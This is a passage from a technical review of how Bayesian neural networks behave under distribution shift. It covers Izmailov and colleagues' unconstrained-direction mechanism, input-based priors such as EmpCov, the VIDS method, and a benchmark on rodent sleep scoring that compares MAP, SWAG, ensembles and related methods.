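Suppose the river network has two rain gauges, A and B, whose readings are equal on all 200 days. A hidden unit receives $w_A x_A + w_B x_B$, so the training data provide information only about the sum $w_A + w_B$. The difference $w_A - w_B$ never affects a training prediction, so it keeps its prior variance, which is 2 if each weight has a prior variance of 1.

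One day, gauge A reads 3 and gauge B reads 1. The unit receives

$$3w_A + w_B = 2(w_A + w_B) + (w_A - w_B).$$

The data determine the first part, but the second part adds a variance of 2. MAP training gives the two weights the same value, so their difference is zero and the network predicts as if both gauges had read 2.

Izmailov and colleagues prove the general result for a first layer with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. If every training input satisfies $\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$ for some constants, then the posterior of the corresponding combination of weights and bias equals its prior, while MAP training sets that combination to zero. If a test input violates the equation, the violation therefore changes the Bayesian average but not the MAP prediction.

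They checked this on MNIST by calculating the images' principal components, the directions in which the images vary, ordered from most to least variation. Along the directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights had nearly the same spread as the prior, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation made the Bayesian average's predictions worse but hardly affected MAP's. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

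A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over the image, so no weight is specific to an edge pixel. The layer is still vulnerable to linear dependence within the patches that the filter covers. Moving a digit sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged, but random noise breaks the relationships between neighbouring pixels. This fits the results, in which Bayesian networks coped best with images that were shifted, rotated, scaled or sheared, and did badly on noise.

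The damage also occurred without artificial corruption. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were nearly 20 points less accurate than MAP. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another collection of natural photographs, the Bayesian network did better than MAP but much worse than a deep ensemble.

### Why cruder approximations are less vulnerable

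A deep ensemble averages MAP solutions, all of which have near-zero weights in the untested directions. SWAG records weights late in training, after the penalty has shrunk them in those directions. Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of a network that is close to a MAP solution.

Mean-field inference is less vulnerable for a different reason. In the two-gauge example, suppose the data reduce the posterior variance of $w_A + w_B$ to about 0.02, while $w_A - w_B$ keeps its variance of 2. The mean-field approximation shrinks to fit inside this narrow posterior, as in the earlier two-weight example, and gives each weight a variance of about 0.02. The variance of the difference is then 0.04 instead of 2, which removes uncertainty that would have made the predictions worse in this case.

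An approximation that models all correlations between weights would lose this protection. Izmailov and colleagues show that the best unrestricted Gaussian matches the prior in weight directions that the training data don't constrain. Mean-field networks are still vulnerable to pixels that are always zero in training, since matching the prior of a single weight requires no correlations.

The paper compares the three methods using a fully connected network on MNIST.

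| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Mean-field inference was at least as accurate as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on all six corruptions. It was more accurate than MAP on three and less accurate on the other three, so its average advantage of about two points over MAP depends heavily on which corruptions the experiment included.

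The mechanism does not explain every result. Langevin sampling also adds noise in directions that the data do not constrain, and if it runs long enough, the weights in those directions should spread out as widely as the prior allows. Yet Langevin sampling was the most accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The companion paper does not discuss this discrepancy. Either the sampler did not fully explore those directions or something else contributes to the failure of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

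### The same problem with very few examples

A small training set misses, by chance, some of the directions in which the data can vary. Fifty MNIST images, each with 784 pixels, can vary in at most 49 independent directions, so there are at least 735 in which they do not vary at all. A test image from the same source will usually differ from the training images in some of these directions, so a network may behave as if under covariate shift.

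Izmailov and colleagues trained fully connected networks on small subsets of MNIST and tested them on ordinary digits.

| Training images | MAP | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

Averaging over weights was most harmful when data were scarcest, which is the opposite of what the usual argument for Bayesian networks predicts. This also seems to contradict Raina and Schmah, whose Bayesian LeNet-5 was much more accurate than a point estimate after training on 500 images. But the two Bayesian networks had very different posteriors. Raina and Schmah's weights kept standard deviations of about 0.01 or less, so their network never had the widely spread weights that make averaging harmful. Their point estimate also apparently lacked the penalty that the MAP network had here.

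Neither experiment shows that an exact posterior must fail on small datasets. An independent Gaussian prior on each weight assumes that an untested pixel could matter as much as any other. That is a poor assumption for images, and a different prior might avoid it.

### Priors based on the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose such a prior, which they call EmpCov. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the incoming weights of each first-layer unit have the prior

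$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$ in the data, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. In the two-gauge example the difference between the readings never varies, so the prior variance in that direction is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the readings of 3 and 1 would add a variance of 0.002 to the unit's input instead of 2. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

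For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. It also improved results for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the Bayesian network became competitive with a deep ensemble. Under reduced contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than MAP.

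On MNIST, EmpCov did little to help the convolutional network on brightened or foggy images. Brightening raises the average pixel value by 1.44 standard deviations, and fog raises it by 0.89. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights, which can push a ReLU unit to zero across the whole image. A second prior, SumFilter, keeps that sum close to zero. With it, the Bayesian network matched or beat MAP on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and edges only.

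Each prior therefore corrects a particular weakness, so choosing one requires knowing what kind of shift to expect. EmpCov also assumes that directions with more variation should have larger weights. This assumption failed when Izmailov and colleagues altered ten pixels in each training image to reveal the digit's label, then tested on images without this clue. The misleading pixels varied a lot, so the prior allowed them large weights. In the fully connected network, EmpCov reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 86.9%. The convolutional network was 64.3% accurate with the ordinary Gaussian prior and 64.4% with EmpCov, compared with 48.6% for MAP and 73.0% for a deep ensemble.

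EmpCov probably also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. With this prior, a disagreement between the two gauges hardly affects the forecast or its uncertainty, so users could not tell from the network's output that a gauge had failed. The paper reports accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration for EmpCov, but no results on detecting unfamiliar inputs. With forty training examples, a direction may also be constant only by chance, and the prior would then suppress an input that matters.

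### A prior that depends on the new input

In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, a new input without its target provides no information about the weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, instead make the prior depend on the new input, so that uncertainty can increase when that input is far from the training data.

For two classes, their prior has a simple form. If $p_i$ is the probability that weights $\theta$ give to one of the classes at training input $x_i$, and $p^*$ is the corresponding probability at the new input $x^*$, then

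$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \;\propto\; p^*(1-p^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The product $p^*(1-p^*)$ is 0.25 when $p^*$ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when $p^*$ is 0.99. The prior therefore favours weights that give the uncertain prediction at $x^*$ by a factor of about 25. It also penalises confident predictions at the training inputs, but there the labels can outweigh the penalty.

Fitting a new posterior for each test input would take too long. VIDS instead trains a network conventionally, then fixes every layer except the last. A second network takes a summary of the training inputs together with the new input and returns a mean and variance for each weight in the final layer.

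Training the second network requires examples of shifted data, which are usually unavailable. Slavutsky and Blei instead draw many small random samples from the training set, which often differ from the full set by chance. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the future test data. The guarantee is weak in practice. With the inputs divided into only five groups, the proof requires about 350 million samples to get a total difference of at most 0.2 with 95% probability, whereas the experiments used 10 or 30.

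The proof also assumes that the test data contain only kinds of input that occur in training. This excludes the constant pixel, because a pixel that is black in every training image is black in every sample too. The second network could still generalise to such a case, but its training includes no examples of one.

The experiments compare VIDS with SNGP, DUE and density uncertainty layers, three methods that assign more uncertainty to more unusual inputs. In a simulated regression, training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1, and the noise grew with the input. VIDS had a root mean squared error of 0.068, and the other methods ranged from 0.081 to 0.488. In a simulated classification task with the middle of the input range missing from training, VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the best alternative.

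On real data, VIDS was the most accurate method in six image classification tests, three with corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and three with photographs of faces. On three tabular regression datasets, its error was the lowest or close to it. But about 10% of the training images in the classification tests came from the shifted group, so the shift was not entirely new to the network. The tests on real data measured only accuracy and squared error, although VIDS is meant to estimate uncertainty. The comparison omits a MAP network, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian network with a fixed prior, so it does not show how much the adaptive prior contributes.

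### Scoring sleep in other laboratories

Most of these experiments use artificially corrupted data. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on naturally occurring shifts. The task was to label each four-second window of a rodent's brain and muscle signals as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

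The training data came from 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice, with about 3.5 million labels. The shifted data came from five other cohorts. One consisted of mice with narcolepsy, and the other four came from outside laboratories and included mutant mice and rats. The outside laboratories also recorded a different type of brain signal in one of the three input channels, so their data differed from the training data in several ways at once.

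The study used U-Sleep, a convolutional network developed for human sleep, and CNN-GRU, which combines convolutions with a recurrent layer that carries information from one window to the next. The table shows the mean log predictive density, for which higher is better. SWA (stochastic weight averaging) uses only the average of the weights that SWAG records, so it is a point estimate. VGD (variational gradient descent) adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights. MultiSWA and MultiSWAG are ensembles of SWA and SWAG solutions.

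| Method | U-Sleep, ordinary | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, ordinary | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | −0.186 | −0.481 | −0.161 | −0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.185 | −0.460 | −0.157 | −0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.186 | −0.481 | −0.161 | −0.423 |
| Mean-field | −0.213 | −0.415 | −0.172 | −0.390 |
| VGD | −0.181 | −0.473 | −0.148 | −0.356 |
| Langevin sampling | −0.152 | −0.362 | −0.143 | −0.375 |
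| SWA | −0.141 | −0.435 | −0.135 | −0.396 |
| SWAG | −0.138 | −0.376 | −0.137 | −0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.142 | −0.299 | −0.141 | −0.347 |
| MultiSWA | −0.133 | −0.315 | −0.133 | −0.382 |
| MultiSWAG | −0.133 | −0.311 | −0.136 | −0.352 |

Deep ensembles had the best score under shift for both architectures. For U-Sleep, an ensemble of ten also raised the macro F1 score, which balances missed and false detections and averages over the sleep stages, from 76.0 to 82.1. Part of the benefit may come from averaging out unstable training, which helps regardless of how well the ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty. Under shift, the 95% interval for U-Sleep's MAP score was ±0.149, more than twice the ±0.064 for CNN-GRU, and the ensemble's gain was also more than twice as large for U-Sleep.

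The evidence for mean-field inference is weaker. With both architectures, it scored worse than MAP on ordinary data and better on shifted data, but both shifted scores lie within MAP's interval. The last-layer Laplace approximation matched the MAP results to three decimal places, probably because 3.5 million labels make the final layer's posterior so narrow that samples from it are almost identical.

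Comparing SWAG with SWA separates the effect of averaging predictions from that of further training. On ordinary data, SWA alone achieved almost all of SWAG's improvement over MAP, so a better point estimate explains the gain. On shifted data, SWA achieved only about 44% of the improvement with either architecture. The rest came from averaging predictions over SWAG's distribution of weights, which is some of the clearest evidence that weight uncertainty itself can help on shifted data.

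### Detecting unfamiliar recordings, artifacts and disagreement

Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether predictive entropy could identify recordings from the shifted cohorts. U-Sleep's AUROC was 0.72 with MAP, 0.71 with mean-field inference, 0.81 with a deep ensemble and 0.83 with MultiSWAG.

Two older sleep-scoring programs, Spindle (0.88) and Somnotate (0.86), were the best at detecting unfamiliar recordings, although neither uses a distribution over network weights. However, Somnotate estimated probabilities for those recordings badly, as shown by its log predictive density on the shifted data, which was the worst at −0.863.

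Entropy was less reliable at finding windows with signal artifacts, such as those caused by electrical interference. With U-Sleep, MAP had an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance, and Langevin sampling had an AUROC of 0.66, the highest. Entropy was more useful for deciding which windows to leave to a person. The area under U-Sleep's risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.054 with MAP to 0.026 with MultiSWAG.

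No method systematically improved the detection of windows on which two human scorers disagreed, and every method had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77. Disagreement between experts may reflect ambiguous signals or different scoring habits, which averaging over weights cannot resolve. The aleatoric part of the entropy did not consistently identify these windows better than total entropy, although one might expect it to if the disagreement has these causes. The epistemic part was generally worse.

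### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

Jordahn and colleagues found that fitting a distribution around each ensemble member usually made large ensembles worse on ordinary test data but could improve results on data from outside the training distribution. A user may therefore have to choose which kind of data to do well on.

In the sleep study, MultiSWAG had a better log predictive density than MultiSWA on shifted data, by 0.004 for U-Sleep and 0.030 for CNN-GRU, but no better on ordinary data. This agrees with Jordahn and colleagues. The comparison with a plain deep ensemble showed the reverse, with MultiSWAG better on ordinary data and slightly worse on shifted data for both architectures. MultiSWA is the better control because its members have had the further training that MultiSWAG's members have had, but have no distribution around them. The plain ensemble's members are MAP networks without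 that training.

MultiSWAG does better when the methods are ranked within each cohort than when their scores are averaged. Its average rank for log predictive density on the shifted cohorts was 4.7, compared with 6.2 for the deep ensemble. The ensemble has the better average score, which must come from larger advantages in fewer cohorts. With only five cohorts, some containing four recordings, it is uncertain which of the two methods is better.

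### Why the findings conflict

The sleep study and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments tested different posteriors, which may explain why they seem to support opposite conclusions about Bayesian networks under shift. Most of the methods in the sleep study start from a MAP solution, and a deep ensemble combines several. If training leaves the weights small in directions that the training data don't constrain, averaging such networks captures their disagreement without adding much noise from those directions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead samples those directions across the full width of the prior. A result for one of these methods is therefore poor evidence about another, even though all are called Bayesian deep learning.

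Methods that approximate the exact posterior more closely are not always more accurate on data that differ from the training data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Langevin sampling with a cyclical learning rate made the same prediction as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference for the exact posterior, 81% of the time and was 76.4% accurate. Plain Langevin sampling agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only 78% of the time but was 78.8% accurate. Mean-field inference had both the lowest agreement of the three, at 75%, and the lowest accuracy.

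The type of shift also matters. A near-exact posterior is most vulnerable to noise, which breaks relationships among the inputs that held throughout training. Rotating or moving an image preserves more of these relationships. A change of laboratory or species could break or preserve them, and nobody has run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the sleep data to find out. Cooling the posterior has mixed effects for a similar reason. In the companion paper, cooling improved accuracy on some kinds of noise but reduced it on brighter and striped MNIST images.

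Whether a Bayesian method appears to succeed can also depend on the baseline. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mean-field inference scored four points higher than a single network but almost two points lower than a deep ensemble. A 2026 study of steerable networks, whose layers respond predictably when an image is rotated, reported 81.8% accuracy for a Bayesian version under added noise, against 75.7% for the comparison network. This is a substantial gain on the kind of shift that hurt Hamiltonian Monte Carlo most, but it would contradict that earlier result only if the Bayesian network's weights kept the full spread of the prior in directions the training data did not test. A gain over one network also does not show that the method would outperform an ensemble.

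Which method does better can also depend on the measure. With a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a better average log-likelihood and ECE than MAP but was less accurate on many corruptions. At high corruption intensities, its log-likelihood and ECE were much worse than those of a deep ensemble.

None of the evidence in favour of Bayesian averaging under natural shift comes from a small training set. The sleep networks learned from millions of labels, so few combinations of their inputs can have gone untested for lack of data. If a network were trained on 200 days of river readings, many more combinations would remain untested, and the width of the prior would matter far more.
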